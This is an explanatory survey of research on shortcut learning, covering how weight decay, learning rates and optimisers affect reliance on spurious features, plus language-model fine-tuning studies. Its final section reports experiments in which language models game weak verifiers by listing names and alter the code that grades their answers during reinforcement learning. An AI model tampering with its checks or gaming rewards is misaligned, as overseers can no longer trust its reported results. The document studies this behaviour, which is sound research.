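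The other method is Automatic Feature Reweighting, which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*. It gives more weight to held-out examples that the original network predicts badly. The weight is proportional to exp(−γq), where q is the probability the network gave to the correct label and γ controls how strongly the weight depends on q. With γ = 4, an example with q = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with q = 0.9. Badly predicted examples tend to come from the minority, so this weighting balances the groups without group labels.

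The experiments on class balancing are also good evidence that features can survive a collapse in worst-group accuracy. A CelebA network trained with upweighting did very badly on the worst group. After class-balanced retraining, it came within one standard deviation of the best network trained with class balancing from the start.

However, balance cannot be the whole explanation. When LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar refitted the final layer on CivilComments with balanced classes, it improved substantially only if the comments were new to the network. Retraining seems to need new examples to expose the errors, and the mix of groups in those examples then seems to largely determine how much the new layer relies on the shortcut.

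## How weight decay, learning rate and optimiser change the outcome

Training settings can determine how much a network relies on a shortcut, before any correction by retraining the final layer. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on the same images at several learning rates. Its accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% across these rates on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

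### Weight decay as a way out of a shortcut

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step, so it favours solutions with a small norm, which is the length of the vector of all the weights. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, base a general account of shortcuts on this preference. They assume that a network can fit the training data perfectly using either the shortcut or the core feature, and that the shortcut solution has the larger norm. In their account, the network reaches the shortcut solution first. The gradient of the loss is then almost zero, so weight decay causes most of the further change in the weights and slowly moves the network to the core-feature solution.

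The predicted delay follows from the repeated shrinking. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step removes a fraction of the squared norm proportional to ηλ. If the squared norm is V₁ for the shortcut solution and V₂ for the core solution, the number of steps is proportional to

ln(V₁/V₂) / (ηλ)

For η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a ratio of 10, the estimated delay is about 23,000 steps, up to a constant factor. Doubling the weight decay would halve the delay. Only intermediate values of weight decay should produce a delayed switch, because if the decay is too weak, the run ends before the network stops relying on the shortcut, and if it is too strong, the network never fits the data.

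The derivation describes how the norm shrinks, but not how the network switches from one feature to the other. Shrinking all the weights by the same percentage does not change the labels that a ReLU network without bias terms predicts, so a network that relied on the shortcut would still rely on it, only with less confidence. The loss gradient has to cause the switch, but the proof sets that gradient to zero while the network is using the shortcut.

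Truong and Truong tested the account on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured border that matched the class in 95% of training images (p = 0.05). They trained for 200 epochs and measured accuracy on images without borders. They mainly used a small convolutional network, but also tested ResNet-18 with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using the current batch.

| Network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
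|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (λ = 0.001–0.01, 0.05–0.3, 0.5–1) | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet-18, no normalisation (λ = 0.01, 0.1, 1) | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18, batch normalisation (λ = 0.01, 0.1, 1) | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

The ResNet-18 results fit the prediction, but each comes from a single run. The small network did at least as well with weak decay as with intermediate decay, although a caption in the paper places its best performance in the intermediate range.

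The norm was also a poor guide to what the networks had learned. In a ResNet-18 with group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each image, the squared norm fell by 67% from its peak, about as much as with batch normalisation, but accuracy was only 50.5%. Truong and Truong conclude that a shrinking norm is necessary but not sufficient for a network to stop using the shortcut. It may not be necessary either, since the small network's norm fell by less than 1% in the runs with the highest accuracy.

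The delay law failed on CIFAR-10. It predicts that the delay is proportional to 1/λ, but the reported correlation was −0.43. The proposed explanation is that the law works only when the total norm shows which solution the network is using. This holds in modular arithmetic, where the reported fit is very close, but less so for images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% for every weight decay from 0.0001 to 1. In a version of CelebA where the label was smiling and the shortcut was blond hair, stronger decay lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 89.1% to 87.0%.

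### When the shortcut has the smaller norm

Truong and Truong argue that shortcuts need a large norm because they depend on large weights in a few channels, but they also say that networks find shortcuts first because the shortcut solution has the smaller norm. Either solution can have the smaller norm. In the earlier example based on the work of Nagarajan and colleagues, fitting the data from core inputs alone took a weight vector of length 10, while a solution that also used the shortcut needed only 4.1. Weight decay would pull a network towards the shortcut in that case.

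Weight decay can preserve a shortcut even when the solution with the smallest norm would ignore it. Suppose the two-input linear classifier from earlier has a penalty of (λ/2)(c² + s²) added to its exponential loss. The weights now stop growing where the majority margin u = c + s and the minority margin v = c − s satisfy

u exp(u) = 2(1 − p)/λ

v exp(v) = 2p/λ

For p = 0.05, the solutions are:

| Penalty λ | Core weight c | Shortcut weight s | Ratio s/c |
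|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.59 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

Stronger weight decay makes the shortcut weight smaller but increases it relative to the core weight. Without weight decay, the ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight would eventually fall to zero. Weight decay stops that slow improvement partway, much as ending the run early would.

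In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a related result for linear regression with a ridge penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In their setup, the label depends only on the core inputs and noise, and the spurious inputs are correlated with the core inputs. To measure reliance on the spurious inputs, they replace an example's core inputs with unrelated ones and calculate the covariance between the trained model's output and the original label. Any positive covariance must come from the spurious inputs.

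With no penalty and plenty of data, the covariance is close to zero, because ordinary regression recovers the true weights. A penalty changes this because sharing weight between correlated inputs is cheaper. Two weights of ½ have squares that add up to ½, while the square of a single weight of 1 is 1. For one core input and one spurious input, each with variance 1 and with correlation α between them, their formula reduces to

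α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

where τ is an effective penalty, close to the ridge penalty when data are plentiful. For α = 0.9, the covariance is 0.20 at τ = 0.1, peaks at 0.28 near τ = 0.44 and falls to 0.07 at τ = 10. The fall does not mean that the model has switched to the core input. A large penalty shrinks the whole output, and the spurious weight keeps rising relative to the core weight, from 0.31 of its size at τ = 0.1 to 0.88 at τ = 10.

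Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data and uncorrelated core inputs, the penalty that minimises ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rises with the penalty. Choosing weight decay by average validation loss would therefore select a model that uses the spurious feature.

Removing the penalty does not necessarily prevent reliance on spurious inputs. They also studied very wide networks with a fixed random first layer, in which only the output weights are trained. Even without a penalty, such a network behaves like a penalised regression. The size of this built-in penalty depends on the activation function. In their simulations, it was about 0.05 with a tanh activation, and the network relied on the spurious inputs. With a nearly linear activation, it was about 0.005, and the network barely relied on them. The theory describes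 fully trained models with fixed features, so it cannot predict when a network that learns its features would start or stop relying on spurious inputs.

In experiments, penalising large weights has both increased and reduced networks' reliance on shortcuts. Treny Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, trained a small ReLU network to separate handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s, with a shortcut that was wrong in 5% of training examples. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a stronger penalty on squared weights increased reliance on the shortcut, and accuracy with the shortcut reversed fell well below chance. But in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on coloured digits from 71.7% to as much as 89.7%.

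The difference may come from how well the networks still fitted the exceptions. Treny Ortega's main comparison used penalties strong enough to hold the training loss at 0.10, about half the loss of a classifier that uses only the shortcut. A network with that loss can still fit many exceptions badly. A milder penalty may let the network fit the exceptions while discouraging it from memorising them one by one, which would favour the core feature. This explanation would also be consistent with Idrissi and colleagues' benchmark results, where dropping both strong weight decay and early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy.

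Weight decay can matter more than extra information about the features. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports experiments on the DecoyDERM dataset with methods that use masks to mark features. For four methods, independence from spurious features correlated strongly with weight decay and much more weakly with the share of masks available. Weight decay had no effect on another method, whose accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks.

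### Large learning rates and confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues mostly trained at a constant learning rate, without weight decay, until the network classified every training example correctly. The shortcut was the colour of the digit in Colored MNIST, a brighter second digit in Double MNIST, and a handwritten digit next to a photograph in MNIST-CIFAR. The minority share was 0.025 in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST. In MNIST-CIFAR it was 0.25 for the fully connected network and 0.1 otherwise. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable.

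| Dataset and network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA, Swin Transformer (worst group) | 0.0000001–0.0001 | 40.9% | 48.2% |

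The learning rate mattered much more for the deep networks than for the fully connected ones. The gain on CelebA was modest, and accuracy on the worst group was still below 50%.

Higher learning rates also made the networks easier to compress. Barsbey and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of each network's neurons and recorded how much of its accuracy remained. For the ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, the average share of accuracy retained rose from 25% to 77% as the learning rate increased.

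They attribute the robustness to what happens after the network has learned the shortcut. Large steps make the weights, and therefore the outputs, grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident, even on minority examples that it gets wrong. The loss on these wrong answers keeps growing with confidence, while confident correct answers have almost no loss.

Suppose a network uses only the shortcut, the minority fraction p is 0.025, and the margin is k for majority examples and −k for minority ones. As k rises from 1 to 5, the minority's share of the total loss grows from 10% to 95%. Its share of the gradient with respect to the outputs grows somewhat less, from 7% to 79%, because under the logistic loss that gradient never exceeds 1 for any example. At k = 5, most of the gradient therefore comes from minority examples, as if they had been given extra weight. A high learning rate then causes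 large changes in the neurons that carry the shortcut, whereas at a low rate the network can keep those neurons and memorise the minority examples.

Two observations suggest this mechanism, but neither shows that the confident errors caused the improvement. Across several datasets, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples during training. In a ResNet-18 trained at a high learning rate, nearly all the neurons that responded mainly to the core feature after about ten steps still did so at the end of training, while many that responded mainly to the shortcut no longer did.

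Barsbey and colleagues found that the average losses of majority and minority examples were closer at low learning rates than at high ones, on both Colored MNIST and Double MNIST. This is evidence against Puli and colleagues' suggestion that large steps help by making the margins of the two groups more equal.

Late training had little effect in these experiments. When Barsbey and colleagues kept training a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST until its training loss was below 0.00001, test accuracy hardly changed at either high or low learning rates. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a network that started at a rate of 0.1 kept nearly all the benefit of the high rate when the rate had dropped to 0.001 by step 1,000. The outcome seems to have depended on the early steps, and a longer run at a low rate did not make up for the lack of early steps at a high one.

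### Gradient noise and stochastic collapse

Large steps also amplify the noise that comes from estimating each gradient on a small batch. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that this noise can simplify a network by pulling it towards states that SGD cannot leave. For example, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are also zero, so the neuron stays inactive. Two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates and therefore remain identical.

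The noise pulls the weights towards zero because it shrinks as they approach zero. Suppose that at each step the noise multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average does not change, but one increase and one decrease leave the weight at 0.75 of its original size. Over many steps, the typical weight shrinks towards zero unless the loss gradient pushes it up fast enough.

Chen and colleagues found that higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At a rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000. Training longer at that rate before cutting it to 0.01 still improved the final test accuracy, and it also left fewer independent neurons.

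They explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network, which learns separate patterns, or modes, in the data. A mode of strength m cannot grow if

m < ηζ²/2

where η is the learning rate and ζ is the size of the gradient noise. In their model, the weak modes are mostly noise in the training labels, so suppressing them improves accuracy on new data. When the learning rate falls, the threshold falls with it and some modes can grow again, but the closer a mode has come to zero, the longer it takes to recover.

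This may not help with a shortcut, because the noise suppresses weak modes whether or not they are spurious. Chen and colleagues did not test spurious features, but their equations show what could go wrong. Suppose the shortcut has strength 1, the core feature has strength 0.3, and features below a threshold of 0.4 shrink. The network learns the shortcut while the core feature shrinks towards zero. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowers the threshold to 0.04, so the core feature can grow again. For every step at the high rate, the core feature would typically need almost four steps at the low rate to recover. A long high-rate phase would therefore delay learning of the core feature, even though it made the network simpler.

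Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained at high learning rates were more compressible and relied less on the shortcut, so simplifying a network does not always make it rely more on the shortcut. They also found that accuracy and compressibility improved at learning rates too low to make the activations sparse, so they regard sparsity as a consequence of high learning rates, not as the cause of the better accuracy.

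### Optimisers that learn features evenly

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam also divides by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so weights with small gradients still move. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network to separate handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s, with a red or green patch in the corner as the shortcut. When the colours were swapped at test time, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. This supports the view that SGD's simplicity bias makes networks rely more on shortcuts.

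*To Use or not to Use Muon* shows that the ranking can reverse. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix to be about the same size in every direction the update affects. In a simplified linear network, SGD learns the strongest pattern first and then weaker ones, while a simplified version of Muon learns all of them at the same speed.

In the digit experiment mentioned earlier, SGD did better with a faint spurious pixel and Muon with a bright one, because SGD concentrated on whichever feature was stronger while Muon learned both at once. The pixel's position always matched the digit (p = 0), so nothing in the training data favoured the digit's shape over the pixel. The reversal also appeared when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel.

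This comparison used the checkpoint from each optimiser that performed best on digits without the pixel. Choosing these checkpoints requires knowing about the shortcut and having data without it.

After the peak, training strengthened the shortcut, and accuracy fell on images where the digit and the pixel indicated different labels. A probe on the last hidden layer could still read both features perfectly, but the pixel had gained influence over the output. With SGD, the balance between the two features stabilised within 100 epochs, and the network still classified more of the conflicting images by the digit's shape than by the pixel.

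Weight decay can also reverse an optimiser's advantage. Treny Ortega compared SGD, using an ordinary penalty on squared weights, with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step. The shortcut had the same total strength whether it occupied 4 extra inputs, like a small bright patch in an image, or 196, like a faint tint over the whole image. The table gives accuracy with the shortcut reversed, at the same training loss of 0.10.

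| Training method | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |
| SGD with a cap on each weight | 76.4% | 20.8% |

SGD's penalty limits the total squared weight, so the number of inputs carrying the shortcut doesn't matter. AdamW's decay acts more like a separate cap on each weight. If no weight can exceed B, a neuron's response to a shortcut of length 1 spread evenly over k inputs can reach at most B√k, which is 2B for the patch and 14B for the tint. Adding such a cap to SGD reproduced almost the whole effect, while Adam with the ordinary penalty showed no clear reversal.

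This is also a problem for Truong and Truong's explanation, which uses the total norm of the weights to predict when a network stops relying on a shortcut, although they trained with AdamW. If AdamW mainly limits the size of individual weights, a shortcut spread over many weights could persist under strong weight decay even when its total norm is large.

Treny Ortega's experiment used one small task and 64 hidden units. Doubling the shortcut's strength eliminated AdamW's disadvantage on the spread-out version. Deep networks transform their inputs at every layer, so a watermark that covers a few pixels might affect many inputs to a later layer. Predicting AdamW's effect on a dataset like Waterbirds would require measuring how widely the background is spread at each layer.

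## Language models trained for longer

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) provides the clearest evidence against the claim that longer training strengthens shortcuts. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT Base on MultiNLI for 20 epochs instead of the typical three or four. Accuracy on sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer kept rising for about five epochs after average accuracy had levelled off.

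They studied word overlap as the shortcut, rather than the negation words from the earlier MultiNLI experiments. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" implies "The doctor mentioned the manager". But "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists".

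### Exceptions that took longer to learn

MultiNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. Only 727 of them are pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first but the second does not follow from it. To measure reliance on word overlap, Tu and colleagues used HANS, a set of 30,000 template-based pairs introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). Every HANS pair has complete overlap, but the second sentence follows from the first in only half of them, so a model that relies only on overlap scores 50%.

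With longer training, BERT Base scored 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs barely differed (84.5% and 84.0%). The gap on HANS is only a rough estimate of what longer training added, because two teams obtained the scores and the five runs by Tu and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

The accuracy curves within the runs are better evidence. On held-out MultiNLI pairs, average accuracy levelled off around epoch 5, but it levelled off around epoch 10 for pairs with at least 80% overlap whose second sentence does not follow from the first. Training loss on such pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

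BERT still relied heavily on overlap after this training. If it correctly classified every HANS pair that fits the shortcut, its score of 62.5% means it got 25% of the exceptions right, up from about 8% at the earlier score of 53.8%.

To find out where the improvement came from, Tu and colleagues removed training pairs that contradicted the shortcut, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. The models had therefore learned from the exceptions in MultiNLI, and pretraining alone did not stop them from relying on the shortcut.

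The results for the three types of HANS pair fit this explanation. About 85% of the 727 exceptions in MultiNLI are of the first type in the table, and both models did best on that type.

| Type of pair | Example of an exception | BERT Base | RoBERTa Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different order | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole clause reused | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 59.1% | 70.0% |
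| Consecutive words reused | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 52.7% | 63.9% |

Training for longer on data that contained exceptions was not enough without pretraining. A BERT network trained from random weights with the same 20-epoch procedure scored 49.9% on HANS. RoBERTa Large, which has more weights than BERT Base and was pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

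Longer training also helped much less on a harder task. Tu and colleagues trained BERT to recognise whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The shortcut is to answer yes when both questions contain the same words, which fails on pairs in the PAWS test set such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" BERT Base scored 36.1% on PAWS, barely above the 33.5% in earlier work. The Quora data contain only 247 pairs for which the shortcut fails in this way, and the sentences in PAWS are longer and more complex than those in HANS. Even models trained directly on about 12,000 PAWS pairs had difficulty reaching 90%, whereas models trained on as many HANS pairs quickly reached 100%.

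This result differs from the one on CelebA, even though both networks saw a small set of exceptions many times. One difference is that Tu and colleagues drew all pairs at their natural rate, while the collapse on CelebA occurred when LaBonte and colleagues gave the rare class extra weight. Tu and colleagues leave open why BERT did not overfit to the exceptions.

### Few-shot fine-tuning that strengthened the shortcut

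Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning made a model rely more on word overlap (*Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*). They used RoBERTa Large with a prompt that places a blank between two sentences. The model chooses one of three labels by comparing the probabilities of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" in the blank. This works to some extent without fine-tuning, so they could measure reliance on the shortcut before and after fine-tuning.

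They fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 pairs per label, using five random samples of each size. The table gives median results for the largest samples. The penalty in the last column discourages the weights from moving far from their pretrained values.

| Training data | Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Ordinary pairs | 51.1% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
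| MultiNLI | HANS | 62.6% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| SNLI | Ordinary pairs | 49.7% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| SNLI | Scramble Test | 64.7% | 50.1% | 55.4% |
| Quora | Ordinary pairs (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| Quora | PAWS (F1) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |

SNLI is another collection of sentence pairs. Its Scramble Test reorders the words in comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man". The F1 score combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive pairs that it identifies.

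The model was not especially good at HANS before fine-tuning. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on HANS, which has two labels, and 33% on MultiNLI, which has three. On HANS pairs that reorder the same words, median accuracy then fell below 10% for exceptions to the shortcut and rose to 100% for pairs that fit it.

More training steps did not cause this change. Utama and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the number of epochs, from 10 to 50 with 32 pairs per label and from 1 to 9 with 512. Accuracy on exceptions dropped in the first epochs and then stayed about level, so later training neither strengthened nor corrected the shortcut. After the same number of training steps, the model trained on fewer pairs did better on HANS.

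Both teams tested RoBERTa Large on HANS, so their results can be compared. The number of exceptions in the small samples is estimated from the 727 in the full dataset.

| Training data from MultiNLI | Method | Exceptions with complete overlap | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prompt | 0 | 62.6% |
| 1,536 pairs | Prompt | About 3 | 54.8% |
| 1,536 pairs | New final layer | About 3 | 52.6% |
| About 393,000 pairs, up to 20 epochs | New final layer | 727 | 77.1% |

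The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Utama and colleagues started with a model that had some ability to use word order, then fine-tuned it on data in which word order almost never mattered. A sample with 32 pairs per label usually contains no complete exception, so the model cannot learn how to handle one by training on the same sample repeatedly. Tu and colleagues gave the model hundreds of exceptions and enough passes over them to learn a more general pattern.

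The few-shot runs are also much shorter. Nine epochs on 1,536 pairs take 1,728 steps with batches of 8, while one epoch on the full dataset takes about 24,600 steps with the batches of 16 that Tu and colleagues used for large models. The few-shot runs therefore don't show that a much longer run on a large dataset would leave the shortcut in place.

In Utama and colleagues' experiments, the penalty recovered about two thirds of the drop on HANS, but only a third on the other two tests. It pulls the weights towards their pretrained values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. The penalty therefore helps only if the pretrained model already has the ability that fine-tuning would damage. Freezing the lowest 18 layers gave a slightly higher HANS score of 61.6%, but reduced accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs to 76.5%.

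### Tracking a planted shortcut during fine-tuning

Few studies have directly measured how strongly a language model relies on a planted shortcut at each stage of training. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) comes fairly close. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models for five epochs and put a marker word that revealed the label in front of 80% of the training examples. The marker was never wrong, so p was zero.

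At each epoch, Dhayalkar used gradients to estimate how much each word influenced the output. The marker's share of the total peaked near epoch 3, while accuracy on text without markers stayed high. This is evidence that reliance on the marker can grow during fine-tuning without a visible drop in accuracy, though the growth stopped before training ended. The estimates cannot replace a test on examples where the marker and the text indicate different labels.

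Dhayalkar links the peak to a "stabilization point", the epoch at which the words that influence the output stop changing much. This point fell at epoch 3 in every run, but the rule gives epoch 3 for any five-epoch run in which the changes shrink steadily, whatever the model has learned. Such a run has four changes between consecutive epochs, and the point is the first epoch at which the average of two consecutive changes is no larger than the median of all four. If the changes shrink steadily, the median is the average of the second and third changes, so the condition is first met at epoch 3.

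Adila and Kang (2021), in *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested it on sentence pairs from a different dataset in which the first sentence entailed the second. As training continued, the model's confidence in the correct label became more strongly correlated with the word overlap between the two sentences. Adila and Kang call the evidence preliminary and acknowledge that another property of the sentences could explain the correlation.

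### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Fine-tuning is a small part of a language model's training. Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers measure the length of pretraining in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was better than the one from 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterwards, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on the science questions in ARC. After fine-tuning, it performed about as well as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

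Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. For OLMo-1B it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per weight, whereas an often-cited estimate of the most efficient ratio is about 20 tokens per weight. In the same experiments, OLMo models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" proposes that longer pretraining can hurt fine-tuned models because it makes them more sensitive to changes in their weights. The paper tests this by training models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Early in pretraining, the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so longer training still gave a better model after the noise was added. Past a certain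 number of tokens, the extra damage outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern, and at higher rates the decline began after fewer pretraining tokens.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the sensitivity to lowering the learning rate during pretraining. Their argument uses sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. Under plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, which is 20 when η is 0.1 and 200 when η is 0.01. Lowering the rate therefore lets the model move into sharper regions, where a given change in the weights does more damage.

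The best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. The model's sharpness and the amount that fine-tuning changed its internal features both stayed steady until the rate fell, then rose. The model also forgot much more during fine-tuning once the rate fell. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

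The learning rate may not be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, and sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens. Both the length of pretraining and the learning rate schedule could therefore matter.

These results are not evidence about spurious features, because the benchmarks measure general abilities and forgetting could weaken a shortcut as easily as a core feature. Longer pretraining could still be connected to spurious features, because a more sensitive model might lose its ability to use word order sooner during few-shot fine-tuning. Researchers could test this by repeating Utama and colleagues' experiment on successive OLMo checkpoints.

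### Simple cues during pretraining

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that Anthropic language models of every size tested got worse at a task called Hindsight Neglect as pretraining continued. The tests covered 15 checkpoints, up to 400 billion tokens. The task asks whether bets were good decisions. In the prompt's worked examples, the good decisions always turn out well, but this pattern is misleading because the outcome and the expected value disagree in the final question.

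The misleading pattern here is in the prompt, not the training data, so this result is only indirectly related to the backgrounds in Waterbirds. It also differs from in-context learning that fades, because the models seem to have followed the pattern in the prompt more closely. Performance on another task, a form of logical inference called modus tollens, reversed direction several times in a single run, so a decline at one stage need not continue. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023), a related study, notes that it cannot show how common such declines are, because it used only tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse.

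*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined 1,314 checkpoints from three kinds of language model. Three simple cues explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. As pretraining went on, the models' predictions followed longer and longer word sequences, which fits the view that models learn simple patterns before complex ones. But word frequency is a legitimate clue to the next word, so the result is more about simplicity than about spurious features.

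### Flawed rewards in reinforcement learning

The most direct step-by-step measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Often a program checks each answer and assigns the reward. If the check has a flaw, the model can earn the reward without doing the task. Such an exploit resembles a shortcut because it works in training and fails in real use, although it is a strategy rather than a feature of the input.

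In a controlled experiment, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*) compared two ways of checking a language model's answers. They gave the model descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separated eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A weak checker tested only whether the answer sorted the listed trains correctly, so the model could also earn the reward by naming each eastbound train. A strict checker renamed the trains and their cars before testing the answer, so a real rule would still work but a list of names would fail.

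Two copies of Olmo-3-7B trained for about 500 steps, one with each checker. In the run with the weak checker, the reward the strict checker would have given was also recorded. The two rewards rose together until about step 250. The weak checker's reward then kept rising while the strict checker's levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

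This is good evidence that longer training can strengthen an exploit and that the flaw in the reward caused the increase. The strict reward levelled off but did not fall, so the model seems to have kept its ability to find rules while using the exploit more often. Helff and colleagues studied one kind of puzzle with one model of 7 billion weights, so the timing could be very different in other settings.

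They also compared two released models on 1,000 puzzles. Olmo-3 32B gave no answers of this kind, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which was trained for longer with reinforcement learning, gave 13. This is weaker evidence because accuracy on the easiest quarter of the puzzles also fell, from 99% to 81%. Only two of the 13 answers were in that quarter, so most of the decline had some other cause.

The exploit starts late, whereas a network that relies on the background learns it first. In ordinary supervised training, the shortcut is present in the input from the first step, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce the exploit by chance before the reward can make it more likely.

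A small calculation shows how this creates a delay. Suppose a model uses an exploit in a fraction q of its attempts and always gets a reward of 1 for it, while honest attempts earn h on average. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the log-odds of using the exploit grow at the rate q(1 − q)(1 − h). The time until the model uses it in half of its attempts is

T = (1/q₀ − 1/(1 − q₀) + 2 ln((1 − q₀)/q₀)) / (1 − h)

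where q₀ is the starting fraction and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For q₀ = 0.01 and h = 0.3, T is about 155. Almost half of that time passes before q has grown from 1% to 2%, so the exploit would be nearly invisible for much of the run. If honest attempts earn 0.8 instead, T rises to about 541. Practical algorithms rescale the rewards, so only the general pattern is likely to carry over.

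In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found that the success of honest attempts mattered. They trained two small language models on programming problems and let them alter the code that graded their answers. Many early attempts to alter the code failed. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. Successful tampering then became the dominant behavior. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

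When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept solving them and never returned to tampering. The other solved fewer problems correctly and went back to tampering. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and tampering took over sooner when the limit was lower.

The starting rate is a less useful warning than the calculation suggests. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of sampled attempts use an exploit. In its programming experiments, a higher starting rate did not necessarily mean an earlier onset. One method predicted the onset with a median error of 11.3% after learning from a few reference runs how training reinforces and suppresses different behaviours.

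Exploits can also carry over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares models before and after training on a number puzzle with a flawed reward. On a separate programming benchmark, the exploitation rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 0.04 in the base model to 0.41 after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These figures compare stages of training, so they do not show whether the rate was still rising at the end.

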